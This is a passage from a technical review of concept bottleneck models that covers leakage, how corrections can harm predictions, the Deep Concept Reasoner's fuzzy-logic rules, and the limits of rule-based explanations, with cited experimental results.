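Partial corrections can do harm even without leakage. Suppose a hard-score model has learned the XOR rule perfectly, but its encoder sometimes swaps the values of the two concepts. If the true values are (1, 0), the encoder outputs (0, 1) and the model still predicts the correct label, "yes". If a person then corrects only the first concept, the values become (1, 1) and the label changes to "no". If the encoder's errors always come in such pairs, correcting only one of the two wrong concepts always produces a wrong label, while correcting both does no harm. A poor response therefore does not always indicate leakage, as Parisini and colleagues hold, at least when a person corrects only some of the concepts.

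Leakage is another reason corrections can go wrong. Verghese and colleagues studied hybrid models, in which a correction changes a concept score but leaves the unlabelled neurons unchanged. The label predictor may have learned to combine a particular mistaken score with particular values of those neurons, so correcting the score creates a combination that did not occur in training.

Verghese and colleagues also study benign leakage, which is supposed to leave interventions intact. It requires that the extra information cover what the concepts lack about the label, and that information about each concept stay in the part that a correction changes. They construct cases that satisfy the second condition exactly and the first as closely as one likes, yet in which a correction increases the expected squared error by an arbitrarily large amount. The increase can be this large only because squared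 error has no upper limit. In their construction, the concept is wrong for only a fraction p of inputs and a correction changes nothing for the rest, so classification accuracy could fall by at most p, and p shrinks as the first condition comes closer to holding exactly.

On artificial data with five annotated concepts, Verghese and colleagues checked all 32 combinations of corrections and all 120 orders in which a person could correct the five concepts. When the model had not been trained for interventions, 84% of the orders were harmful. Training it to predict well with every concept corrected removed the harm at the end of the sequence but not at earlier steps.

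For the birds, they drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts from the dataset's 312 attributes and sampled 512 correction orders. They compared hybrids trained for the fully corrected case with hybrids that also had a monotonic loss, which penalizes any single correction that increases the label loss.

| | Trained for full correction | With the monotonic loss added |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with a harmful step along the way | 91.2% | 51.4% |
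| Average of the largest partial harm | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Species accuracy without corrections | 78.21% | 78.11% |

The 91.2% sounds worse than it is, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss rises above its starting value at any point, however slightly. If the loss is cross-entropy, as is usual for classification, an increase of 0.0054 means the typical probability given to the correct species falls by about half a percent. The harm to individual photographs could be much larger, because the average also includes photographs that the same corrections helped. Sets of concepts that left more of the species unexplained produced more harm, so the problem is likely to be worse where concept lists are short.

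Verghese and colleagues tested only hybrids, so it is unclear how far these figures apply to CEMs. RandInt trains a CEM on partial corrections, but it does not specifically penalize corrections that make the label prediction worse. With a linear label predictor, correcting a concept to its true value makes the prediction worse when that concept's weights for the photograph favour the wrong species.

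## The case for keeping some extra information

Extra information can hide evidence and interfere with corrections, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing it would usually produce a worse model. In a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, he accepts that leakage can do harm but rejects the common view that researchers should always try to eliminate it.

### Why incomplete lists need leakage

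A label predictor that receives only faithful copies of the concepts cannot use information that the annotations leave out. If the list of concepts is incomplete, the designer must either give the predictor some task information beyond the concepts or accept lower accuracy.

Completing the list of concepts is rarely possible. Foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, can propose and label concepts without human annotators, but bottlenecks built this way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a sign that the generated lists are incomplete too. The method also requires concepts that people can put into words and a foundation model can recognise, which rules out many specialised tasks.

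Language models can also lose accuracy when extra information is removed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that divides its internal state into known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual for whatever the first two parts fail to reconstruct. Without the residual, its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a short passage continues, levelled off at around 0.31 instead of 0.36. Guessing would score 0.25. The developers kept the residual. Some of the loss may come from poor reconstruction rather than missing concepts, but the model clearly needed an uninterpreted channel to reach the higher score.

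If 22 attributes cannot distinguish two similar species, a list of them also cannot fully explain why a bird belongs to one species, whichever model produced the list. Human experts' explanations of their judgements are partial too. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore sees no reason to prefer a model without leakage if a leaky one predicts the concepts equally well, responds to corrections and gets more labels right. He does not rebut the objection that leakage encourages shortcuts, meaning reliance on accidental patterns in the training data. He considers it a legitimate concern, but one that applies to neural networks in general.

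### Two conditions for benign leakage

The kind of leakage he defends, benign leakage, has a formal definition. It assumes that each concept's representation Ĉᵢ divides into a part C̄ᵢ that an intervention changes and a residual Rᵢ that it leaves alone. Let R stand for all the residuals together, and let the subscript −i mean "all concepts except i". The leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

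- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals contain all the information about the label that the input has and the true concepts lack.
- Localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The part that an intervention changes adds as much information about the label, given the rest of the bottleneck, as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

Suppose there are four equally common species, one for each combination of black or white wings and hooked or straight beak, and only wing colour has annotations. Identifying the species takes two bits, and wing colour provides one of them. Each condition then requires one bit. If the model predicts wing colour perfectly, the result depends on what the residual contains:

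| Content of the residual | Information for sufficiency | Information for localization |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Beak shape | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Beak shape and wing colour | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The residual is harmless only if it contains beak shape and nothing else. If it also contains wing colour, the label predictor can use that colour instead of a person's correction.

A trained model can come close to this division of labour. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a clothing-image classifier has an unlabelled side channel with outputs assigned to particular classes. The output for trousers, which the concepts can identify by themselves, hardly varied between pictures, while the outputs for T-shirts and shirts, which the concepts cannot identify, varied a lot. The model apparently used the channel mainly where the concepts were not enough.

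The definition is weaker when concepts overlap. Suppose the annotators in the four-species example add a concept for dark wings that always has the same value as black wings. Neither concept then adds information once the other is known, so localization requires zero bits from each. A residual that copies wing colour satisfies the condition, even though the label predictor could ignore both scores. The complete bird list has the same problem, because any 111 of the 112 attributes usually identify the species. A residual that encoded the species would come close to satisfying both conditions.

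The conditions also do not guarantee that corrections will help, since that depends partly on how the label predictor uses its inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga makes this point, and Verghese and colleagues later proved it with examples of harmful corrections. He presents benign leakage as necessary for a model to be both accurate and responsive to corrections, but not as a guarantee of either.

### Training with every concept corrected

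To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. For each example, the training procedure sets every concept to its annotated value, leaves the residuals unchanged, and computes the label loss again. The full objective is

task loss + λ × concept loss + λ_int × task loss with all concepts corrected.

The additional term requires one more pass through the label predictor, which increased a CEM's training time by about 10%. Independent training is the extreme case of this objective, in which the label predictor learns only from corrected concepts. RandInt approximates the objective by correcting a random subset of concepts.

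Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under certain assumptions, minimising the loss with all concepts corrected is equivalent to maximising I(Y; R | C), the quantity in the sufficiency condition. After the correction, the bottleneck consists of the true concepts C and the residuals R. The expected cross-entropy loss is then H(Y | C, R) plus a penalty for any difference between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones. The best possible predictor reduces that penalty to zero, which leaves

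H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The data fix H(Y | C), so the encoder can lower the loss only by putting more of the label information that the concepts lack into the residuals. This information is again at most I(Y; X | C), and residuals that reach that limit are sufficient.

The theorem assumes that the label predictor can represent the true probabilities, which a linear predictor often cannot do, as the XOR task showed. It also concerns the exact minimum of this one loss over the whole data distribution, whereas real training combines several losses and uses a limited number of examples. When there are few examples, residuals can memorise them. To prevent this on SUN Attributes, a scene dataset with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of the residual neurons during training.

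The theorem assumes that a correction puts the true concepts into the bottleneck, but it does not prove that the residuals contain no copies of them. In the four-species example, the corrected loss can reach zero whether the residual contains beak shape alone or both beak shape and wing colour, so something other than this loss has to favour the benign residual, which contains only beak shape.

He hypothesizes that the simplicity bias of neural networks causes this. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to find simple solutions before complicated ones. During the corrected pass, the label predictor always receives the true wing colour in the same place. Using it there is simpler than having the encoder store the colour again in the residual and having the predictor find it. As support, he cites the network described earlier that received no concept loss. Its 22 overwritten neurons still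 came to predict their concepts fairly well. That result shows that those neurons contained the concepts, but not that the remaining neurons lacked them.

The ordinary task loss also encourages the model to keep a second copy of the wing information in the residual, because the model's own wing score is sometimes wrong and the copy can then help it predict the correct label. Training with all concepts corrected therefore encourages localization at most indirectly.

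### A hybrid model compared with a scalar one

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the approach on the bird dataset using 22 concepts from seven of the 28 attribute groups. He trained a hybrid model with 500 unlabelled neurons and λ_int set to 5, and compared it with an independently trained scalar model.

| | Hybrid with the added loss | Independent scalar model |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
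| Average area under the ROC curve for concepts | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The hybrid identified far more species correctly, with almost the same concept accuracy. After several corrections, it was also more accurate than the scalar model was with all its concepts corrected. This is strong evidence against the claim that leakage necessarily makes a model unresponsive to a person's corrections.

The added loss had similar effects on four other tasks, provided that corrections left the extra information in place. On the animal task with only nine concepts, jointly trained scalar models with the added loss started out more accurate than independent ones, but lost some of that accuracy as corrections overwrote the scores that carried the leaked information.

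Verghese and colleagues also tested the added loss in hybrid experiments with sets of 50 bird attributes. Correcting all 50 raised the average label loss by 0.0198 in models trained without the added loss, but lowered it by 0.0019 in models trained with it. Species accuracy before corrections was slightly higher with the added loss, at 78.21% compared with 77.94%. The mean squared error of the concept scores also rose, from 0.141 to 0.156, so the added loss can make the displayed scores somewhat less accurate.

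The accuracy gap of almost 26 points may partly reflect the scalar model's mistakes in predicting the 22 concepts, as well as the attributes missing from the concept list. The accuracy figures don't show whether the hybrid's unlabelled neurons supply some of those missing attributes, more evidence about the same 22 concepts, which localization is meant to exclude, or both.

Espinosa Zarlenga also asked whether the hybrid uses concepts the way the scalar model does. Both models have linear label predictors, so he listed each model's five largest weights for each species and counted how many the two lists shared.

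| Model compared with an independent scalar model | Average number shared out of five |
|---|---|
| Another independent model, trained from a different random start | 4.45 |
| Hybrid with the added loss | 4.31 |
| Hybrid without the added loss | 2.01 |

With the added loss, nearly all of the hybrid's largest weights belonged to the same named concepts as the scalar model's. The hybrid's predictor has 522 inputs per species, so five chosen at random would have, on average, only about 0.05 inputs in common with the scalar model's top five. The hybrid's list matched the scalar model's about as closely as two scalar models' lists match each other, and this held for lists of other lengths. He asks why the hybrid should not count as interpretable if the scalar model does.

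### What the largest weights leave out

The comparison is good evidence that the hybrid ranks the named concepts sensibly, but it does not measure how much the 500 unlabelled neurons contribute together. For example, if five concepts are present and each has a weight of 2 for some species, together they add 10 to its logit. If each of the 500 neurons has a value of 1 and a weight of 0.1, together they add 50, but the five largest weights still all belong to concepts. A longer list would not help much, since the experiment compares at most about as many inputs as there are concepts.

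The size of a weight also means little without the size of the input it multiplies. A concept score cannot exceed 1, but the unlabelled neurons have no such limit. A neuron with a value of 30 and a weight of 0.1 contributes 3, which is more than the maximum of 2 from a concept with a weight of 2.

The two models predict the concepts about equally well and give their largest weights to nearly the same ones, yet the hybrid correctly classifies about 26 more photographs in every hundred. Most of that difference presumably comes from the combined contribution of the neurons that the weight comparison leaves out.

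A more direct test would remove what those neurons add. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose one that works for any model with an additional channel, including a CEM. They replace the channel's output with a value that does not depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score is how often the prediction stays the same, so a score of 60% means that 40% of predictions changed. Some could change simply because the substituted value is unlike those the label predictor was trained on, so a low score may overstate how much the model relies on the channel.

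Debot and Marra found low scores for models trained only for accuracy, including CEMs. One of their tasks was to add two handwritten digits, where the concepts were the digits' identities. These concepts determine the sum completely, and the CEM's label predictor had hidden layers, so it could have computed the sum from the concepts alone. The CEM still relied on its embeddings. Incomplete concepts can justify some extra information, but this model used more than incompleteness required. Their CEMs were trained with a little RandInt rather than the loss with all concepts corrected, so the result does not show how Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid would score. They also note that a model can respond strongly to corrections while relying heavily on an additional channel.

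Their work helps answer his complaint that critics of leakage rarely define interpretability. They call a model functionally interpretable if a person can follow the function that produces the label, such as a weighted sum. They call a prediction representation interpretable if it uses only inputs that have a human meaning. The hybrid meets the first standard because its predictor is linear, but the more it uses its unlabelled neurons, the further it falls short of the second. His comparison of weights mainly tests whether the function treats the named concepts sensibly.

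The comparison does not apply to a CEM, which has no fixed weight per concept and therefore no single list of the five most important concepts for a species. One could calculate the weights for every photograph and compare those, but the intercept would vary too. Espinosa Zarlenga showed that the added loss makes a CEM trained without RandInt respond to corrections, but this is little evidence of how consistently it weighs the concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) takes the opposite view of CEMs, suggesting that they may be less interpretable than standard bottlenecks because they tend to amplify leakage.

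### Two kinds of partial explanation

An explanation can leave out facts about the bird or part of the model's calculation. When the concept list is incomplete, explanations from both the scalar model and the hybrid leave out facts about the bird, but only the hybrid's explanations also leave out part of what its label predictor used.

Suppose two species differ only in beak shape, which is not on the list of concepts. If a bird from each species receives the same concept scores, the scalar model must give both birds the same label. A person can see that the listed concepts provide no basis for choosing between the species. The hybrid may label both birds correctly, but its concept scores do not show how it distinguished them.

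Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that a person cannot fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its scores, but calls this an unavoidable limitation of any model with incomplete concepts. That is true of the reasons why the bird belongs to its species, but not of the label predictor's calculation, because a person can recompute the scalar model's label from its exact scores and weights. Neither the scalar model nor the hybrid shows how the encoder arrived at the scores, but the hybrid adds a second hidden step, which concerns critics such as Parisini and colleagues. In a later paper, Marcou and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, call an unconstrained residual pathway "inscrutable" and adopt his training loss to keep corrections effective.

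How much the extra information matters depends on the use. A birder who wants the right species and may correct an attribute or two has little reason to give up 26 points of accuracy. A doctor who has to justify a diagnosis from named findings may find a correct answer less useful if its basis is hidden. A scalar model's failure can be informative to that doctor because it may show that the list of concepts needs another one.

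### A trade-off rather than a free gain

*Foundations of Interpretable Models*, which Espinosa Zarlenga wrote with Pietro Barbiero and others in 2025, says that leakage harms interpretability but helps expressivity, the range of tasks a model can learn. The paper counts a model as interpretable to a person if that person, given the same information translated into familiar terms, would reach the same result. By this definition interpretability is a matter of degree, because the person and the model may agree on some inputs but not others.

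This definition shows why task leakage makes a model harder to understand. If altering a picture changes the label from "apple" to something else while the concepts "red" and "edible" stay the same, a person who knows only those concepts cannot follow the change. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* still accepts task leakage as useful when the concepts are insufficient and the designer controls it well. This explains the hybrid's results more convincingly than the suggestion that nothing has been lost. The hybrid became more accurate and still responded to corrections, but its displayed concepts account for less of what it does.

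The paper treats leakage between concepts as always undesirable, because it weakens the match between what a concept means in the model and what it means to a person. For example, a representation of "red" might also encode whether an object is edible. Localization rules out some of this leakage, since a residual must not duplicate a concept that adds information about the label. But it allows the residual to copy redundant concepts and concepts irrelevant to the label, so the 2025 position is stricter.

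A CEM has difficulty meeting either standard. In a hybrid, the named scores and the unlabelled neurons are at least separate, so a researcher can test what each contributes. Correcting a concept in a CEM replaces one whole vector with another, and Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that it is harder to train for localization when a model does not explicitly separate the concept from the residual. A designer can add the loss with all concepts corrected, but that loss alone does not keep beak information out of the wing vector.

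## How a Deep Concept Reasoner builds and applies a rule

A Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) leaves the concept embeddings unchanged but restricts how the model can use them. For each input, small neural networks use the embeddings to build a logical rule, such as "a banana is yellow and not round". The model then applies that rule to the concept scores alone to make its prediction.

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, designed the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) because the individual numbers in an embedding have no meaning. A vector for "yellow" might begin 2.3, 0.3, −3.5, and nobody can say what the −3.5 stands for. A simple label predictor does not solve this, because even a decision tree trained on embeddings produces conditions like "the third entry for yellow is below −2", which a person can check but cannot interpret. The terms of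 a DCR's rules are instead concept scores, which the researchers call truth degrees.

PyTorch Explain's *Deep Concept Reasoning tutorial* replaces the linear label predictor of a Concept Embedding Model (CEM) with a layer that receives both the concept vectors and the concept scores. The concept encoder and the form of the training loss stay the same.

### Logic with degrees of truth

Ordinary logic allows only 0 and 1, so it has no gradual changes for training to follow. Fuzzy logic allows any truth degree in between. DCR uses these three operations:

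not a = 1 − a

a and b = min(a, b)

a or b = max(a, b)

They give the usual answers when a and b are 0 or 1. If "yellow" has a truth degree of 0.85 and "round" has 0.10, then "not round" has 0.90, and "yellow and not round" has min(0.85, 0.90) = 0.85.

Two further operations follow from these. "a implies b" means "not a, or b", which is max(1 − a, b). "a matches b" means that each implies the other:

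min(max(1 − a, b), max(1 − b, a)).

A Deep Concept Reasoner takes its minimum and maximum from Gödel logic but uses the standard negation, 1 − a, where a is a truth degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* defines Gödel negation as 1 when a is 0 and 0 otherwise. That would make "not round" completely false for a fruit with a roundness of 0.10, and it would give training no gradient to follow. The standard negation avoids both problems, but it has the odd effect that a truth degree of 0.5 matches itself only to degree 0.5.

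### Roles

A DCR has a two-layer role network and a two-layer relevance network for each class. Both take one concept's embedding at a time. Each class uses the same pair of networks for every concept, so the model can accept a different number of concepts without retraining. A bird model for 200 species would have 200 pairs and would produce 200 rules for each photograph, one per species.

The role network determines whether a concept enters the rule plainly or negated. For concept i, let φᵢ be its output, a number between 0 and 1, and let pᵢ be the concept's truth degree. The model computes the literal, which is the concept or its negation as it stands in the rule, by matching the two:

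ℓᵢ = min(max(1 − φᵢ, pᵢ), max(1 − pᵢ, φᵢ)).

The literal is pᵢ if φᵢ is 1, and 1 − pᵢ if φᵢ is 0. If the role φᵢ is 0.5, the literal is 0.5 whatever the truth degree pᵢ is.

### Relevance and its temperature

The relevance network determines whether a concept enters the rule at all. It first gives each of the k concepts an unbounded score sᵢ, and then makes the concepts compete by comparing their scores:

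γᵢ = sᵢ − log(Σₗ exp(sₗ))

rᵢ = σ(γᵢ − τ × γ̄)

Here γ̄ is the average of the γ values, σ is the sigmoid, and rᵢ is the relevance. A developer sets the temperature τ, which controls how many concepts survive. When τ is 1, the logarithm cancels and the formula reduces to

rᵢ = σ(sᵢ − s̄),

where s̄ is the average score. A concept is then relevant if its score is above average, and raising one concept's score makes all the others less relevant. Rules tend to include about half of the concepts.

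A higher temperature τ produces longer rules. If 112 concepts all have the same score, each has a relevance of 0.09 at τ = 0.5, 0.50 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 2. Barbiero and colleagues tried seven temperatures between 0.1 and 10 on the bird dataset to study this effect.

Most of the paper's other experiments set τ to 100, which effectively switches the competition off. No γ value can exceed zero, so no single γᵢ can be lower than their sum, k × γ̄. The quantity inside the sigmoid is therefore at least (τ − k) × log k when τ is larger than k. With three concepts and τ = 100, that minimum is about 107, so the relevance of every concept is practically 1.

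The published rule lengths partly agree with this calculation. The rules contain both concepts in the XOR and Dot tasks and all three in the Trigonometric task, although the third is irrelevant to the label. But the average rule length is 1 out of 3 concepts on CelebA and 13.6 out of 30 on Mutagenicity, a set of molecules that the model classifies as mutagenic or not. These two averages do not fit the formula at τ = 100, so the settings or the way of counting must have differed.

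Debot and Marra removed the competition from their own version and used a plain sigmoid for each relevance to avoid tuning the temperature.

### Applying the rule

To remove irrelevant concepts, the model replaces each literal with "if relevant, then the literal":

max(1 − rᵢ, ℓᵢ).

If the relevance is 0, this equals 1, which has no effect when the model joins the terms with "and". If the relevance is 1, it equals the literal. The prediction for the class is the smallest of these terms:

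ŷ = minᵢ max(1 − rᵢ, ℓᵢ).

Barbiero and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a soft, yellow fruit that is not round, and the rule "not round and yellow":

| | Soft | Round | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth degree | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Role | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Relevance | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Literal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Literal after the relevance filter | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The prediction for "banana" is min(1, 1, 1) = 1. The role network negated "soft", and "not soft" is false for this fruit, but that literal doesn't affect the result because its relevance is 0. Leaving out softness is correct because bananas can be hard or soft.

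Real outputs are rarely exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the same fruit had these values instead:

| | Soft | Round | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth degree | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Role | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Relevance | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Literal | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Literal after the relevance filter | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The prediction is 0.85, the truth degree of "yellow". Because the model takes the minimum, only the weakest term affects the prediction, so lowering the roundness from 0.10 to 0.05 would leave it at 0.85. Likewise, at each training step, the label error for a class adjusts only the weakest term of its rule.

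The main alternative to taking the minimum is product logic, which multiplies truth degrees for "and". Every literal then affects the result, but long rules become hard to satisfy. Thirteen literals, each with a truth degree of 0.95, give 0.95 with the minimum and only 0.51 with the product.

*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) later generalised this division of labour. A neural network generates a small model for each input, and the computer then executes that model in a form a person can follow. Its analogy is a thermostat with 365 knobs, where only one knob works each day and a light marks which one. The owner has to understand only one knob at a time, but nothing explains why the light marks that knob.

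### One formula for a whole class

Each rule describes a single input. To describe a class, Barbiero and colleagues collect the rules that the model wrote for the training examples, round the values to 0 or 1, and join the resulting rules with "or". In MNIST-Addition, where the model adds two handwritten digits, the formula for a sum of 17 is

(first digit is 9 and second is 8) or (first digit is 8 and second is 9).

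The procedure follows *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021), in which Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues extracted rules from networks that used only concept scores. They ranked the rules by how many examples each covered, then added them to a formula until its accuracy on held-out data stopped improving. Standard logical methods can then shorten the formula. For example, "(person and nose) or (not person and nose)" reduces to "nose".

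The number of examples each rule covers helps identify accidental rules. From 10,000 pairs of digits, the DCR produced 101 rules. One hundred were the correct rules of addition, each covering 72 to 137 examples. The other rule, that 3 and 6 add up to 8, covered a single example.

On selected rules from the XOR, Trigonometric and MNIST-Addition tasks, the rounded and fuzzy versions gave different labels at most 0.02% of the time. The choice of logic almost guarantees this agreement. A minimum is above 0.5 only if all its terms are, a maximum is above 0.5 if any term is, and 1 − a is above 0.5 when a is below 0.5. Rounding before or after the calculation therefore gives the same answer, except for values of exactly 0.5. The labels can still differ if the model picks the class with the highest prediction instead of using a threshold. Product logic doesn't guarantee agreement, because two truth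 degrees of 0.7 both round to 1 but multiply to 0.49, which rounds to 0.

Joining the rules loses information, because the formula does not record which rule belongs to which input. Suppose the model builds the rule "yellow and not round" for ripe bananas and "soft and not round" for a few brown ones. The joined formula counts every soft fruit that is not round as a banana, including a fig, but the model might build a different rule for the fig and classify it correctly. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the global formula may not match the model's exact reasoning.

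### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to a different prediction. To find one, Barbiero and colleagues rank the concepts in a rule by relevance. They invert the truth value of the most relevant concept, then the next, and stop when the prediction changes.

In the second banana table, "yellow" is the most relevant concept. Inverting it lowers its truth degree from 0.85 to 0.15, and the prediction for "banana" also falls to 0.15. The explanation is that this fruit would not have been classified as a banana if it had not been yellow.

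Inverting one concept makes a true conjunction false if that concept's relevance is near 1. Changing the prediction to a different class can take more inversions, because the rule for the new class must also be true. In one published example from the Trigonometric task, all three concepts start absent, and the label changes after the second and third become present.

To compare models, Barbiero and colleagues plotted each model's confidence against the number of inverted concepts and measured the area under the curve. A small area means that the model's confidence falls sharply after only a few inversions.

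| | XOR | Trigonometric | Dot | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCR | 0.344 | 0.255 | 0.394 | 0.705 |
| Decision tree | 0.339 | 0.395 | 0.443 | 0.185 |
| Logistic regression | 0.992 | 0.451 | 0.530 | 0.347 |
| XGBoost | 0.680 | 0.739 | 0.804 | 0.924 |

According to the paper, the DCR has the lowest value on three of the four datasets, but the decision tree's value is slightly lower on XOR. The reported spreads are mostly around 0.4, so the differences between the DCR and the decision tree on the first three tasks mean little.

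On Mutagenicity, the DCR's confidence lasted far longer than the decision tree's as concepts were inverted. Barbiero and colleagues attribute this to the large number of concepts to which the DCR's rules give equal relevance. That cannot be the whole explanation, because one false literal with a relevance near 1 brings a conjunction's prediction close to 0, however many other literals it contains. Either the relevances were well below 1 or the model's rules also changed when the concepts were inverted.

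### Accuracy in the original experiments

For the XOR, Trigonometric, Dot and CelebA tasks, Barbiero and colleagues first trained a CEM and then trained the DCR on its embeddings and truth degrees. They did the same for the tests of temperature and computing time on the bird dataset. Mutagenicity has no concept annotations, so they took 30 concepts from clusters in the internal representations of a network trained on the molecules. They trained the concept encoder together with the rules only in MNIST-Addition.

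The experiments compared the DCR with logistic regression and decision trees that received only the truth degrees, training each model from five random starting points. The DCR's area under the ROC curve was up to about 25% higher. The advantage was largest on Dot and on a modified CelebA task, where the truth degrees lack information that the label depends on. The DCR's final calculation also uses only truth degrees, so the missing information must enter mainly through the choice of rule.

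Logistic regression and decision trees also improved in most cases when given the embeddings, which the CEM had already trained to help predict the label.

MNIST-Addition is a harder test of whether a DCR can discover rules, because the 30,000 training pairs are labelled only with their sums. The model has to work out both what the ten digits are and how they add up. It reached 97.4% accuracy, while four systems given the rules of addition in advance scored between 97.2% and 98.0%.

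Barbiero and colleagues had to make two additions to the basic design to get this result. Without concept labels, the encoder can spread probability across several digits, and the full list of probabilities can then serve as another embedding. To prevent this, they made the encoder sample a single digit for each image during training. They also added a second label predictor, with its own loss, that received only the concept probabilities, so that the model could not rely on the embeddings alone.

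### Later results with other settings

The DCR did less well in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a competing model. All the concept-based models in that comparison used hard scores, and the scalar model in the table below had a label predictor with hidden layers. The table gives percentages of correct labels, except for the birds, where it gives areas under the ROC curve for ten species.

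| Task | Scalar | CEM | DCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Addition, with digit labels | 97.41 | 92.44 | 90.70 |
| The same, without concepts for 0 and 1 | 72.51 | 92.94 | 92.24 |
| Odd or even coloured digits | 99.42 | 99.32 | 98.99 |
| CelebA, three attributes | 50.29 | 65.44 | 35.65 |
| Birds | 55.83 | 57.03 | 50.00 |
| Text reviews, positive or negative | 83.70 | 83.30 | 67.30 |

With two digits missing from the concept list, the DCR beat the scalar model by almost 20 points, which again suggests that the choice of rule supplies information the concepts lack. But on CelebA it scored well below the scalar model, and on the bird dataset it did no better than chance.

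The DCR's poor results in this comparison are more likely to come from the settings than from unfamiliarity with the model, because four of its original designers worked on the comparison. Debot and colleagues used product logic and a temperature of 10. If all 112 bird concepts start with similar scores, that temperature puts nearly all of them into every rule. Product logic then multiplies the literals together, and 112 literals of 0.95 multiply to 0.003. With predictions that close to zero for every species, the model may have had very little to learn from.

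## How far a Deep Concept Reasoner's rules explain its predictions

Anyone who has a DCR's rule and the concepts' truth degrees can recompute the label, because the model calculates it the same way. Barbiero and colleagues therefore call the decision "totally interpretable". But the role and relevance networks build the rule from the concept embeddings, and the rule doesn't show why this input received it rather than a different rule. If the embeddings already reveal the label, the networks can build whatever rule produces that label.

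### Two fruits with the same truth degrees

When a concept's truth degree is exactly 1, its literal equals the role φ, and when it is 0, the literal equals 1 − φ. The role network can therefore set any literal to 1 by matching the concept's truth degree, or to 0 by outputting the opposite. A conjunction is 1 if every relevant literal is 1, and 0 if any relevant literal is 0. So for any list of crisp concept values (each exactly 0 or 1), some rule produces "yes" and another produces "no", under product logic as well as the minimum.

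Suppose a ripe mango has the same truth degrees as the banana in the earlier example, but the networks build a different rule for it:

| | Banana | Mango |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 1 | 1 |
| Round | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow | 1 | 1 |
| Rule for "banana" | not round and yellow | round and yellow |
| Prediction for "banana" | 1 | 0 |

Both labels are correct, and each follows from its rule. Someone who saw only the mango's rule would conclude that the mango is not a banana because it is not round, but the banana isn't round either. The real difference between the fruits, perhaps the texture of the skin, is not on the list of concepts. That difference affected the label through the embedding for "round", which the role network used to choose between "round" and "not round".

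A single fixed rule for bananas would have to give both fruits the same label, but a DCR does not have to. A rule can use each of three concepts as is, negate it or leave it out, so there are 27 possible rules. For any crisp concept values, 8 of them are true and 19 are false.

Uncertain truth degrees limit the model's confidence but barely restrict which label it can choose. A literal can take any value between p and 1 − p, where p is the concept's truth degree. For example, if "round" has a truth degree of 0.10, including it without negation caps the prediction at 0.10. The networks can put the prediction on either side of 0.5 unless every truth degree is exactly 0.5.

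Debot and colleagues proved a similar result for a model that chooses from a stored list of rules. Three rules are enough to produce any yes-or-no label: one that is always true regardless of the concepts, one that requires every concept to be present, and one that requires every concept to be absent. They note that if a model learned these three rules, its rule selector would become "a proxy for y", where y is the label.

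None of this proves that a trained DCR behaves this way. Training could also produce networks that build the same sensible rule for every banana, so finding out requires examining trained models.

### The same problem in feature selection

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) had already found this kind of behaviour in systems that explain a prediction by the features it uses. In these systems, a selector network picks out the important features of an input, such as a few pixels, and a predictor network computes the label from those features alone. When the two networks train together, the selector can identify the label itself and encode it in the choice of features. L2X, an earlier method, classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel. One pixel's value contains far too little information for that, but its position can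 encode the digit the selector identified.

Jethani and colleagues prove that the optimal selector picks at most one feature per input under three common conditions: the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalizes each additional feature.

They also prove that these systems tend to omit features that determine which other features matter. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal troponin level, heart imaging might be the best guide to the risk of death, while a chest x-ray might be more useful if the level is normal. The selector can pick the heart imaging findings for the first patient and the x-ray findings for the second. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which findings it receives, so the explanation need not include troponin. *Hide&Seek* (2026)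 extends the analysis to what it calls switch features, such as one whose sign changes the probability of the label.

A DCR's last step is instead fixed logic, which cannot learn to decode an arbitrary signal. But it doesn't need to, because one mismatched role makes a rule false. The troponin problem applies more directly, since the mango's rule omits whatever led the role network to include "round".

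### Trained models with missing concepts

In a digit-addition experiment, Debot and colleagues showed that trained DCRs use this freedom. They removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1, so a pair of images showing 0 and 3 has the same concept values as a pair showing 1 and 3. In each pair, the only concept present is that the second digit is a 3, but the sums are 3 and 4.

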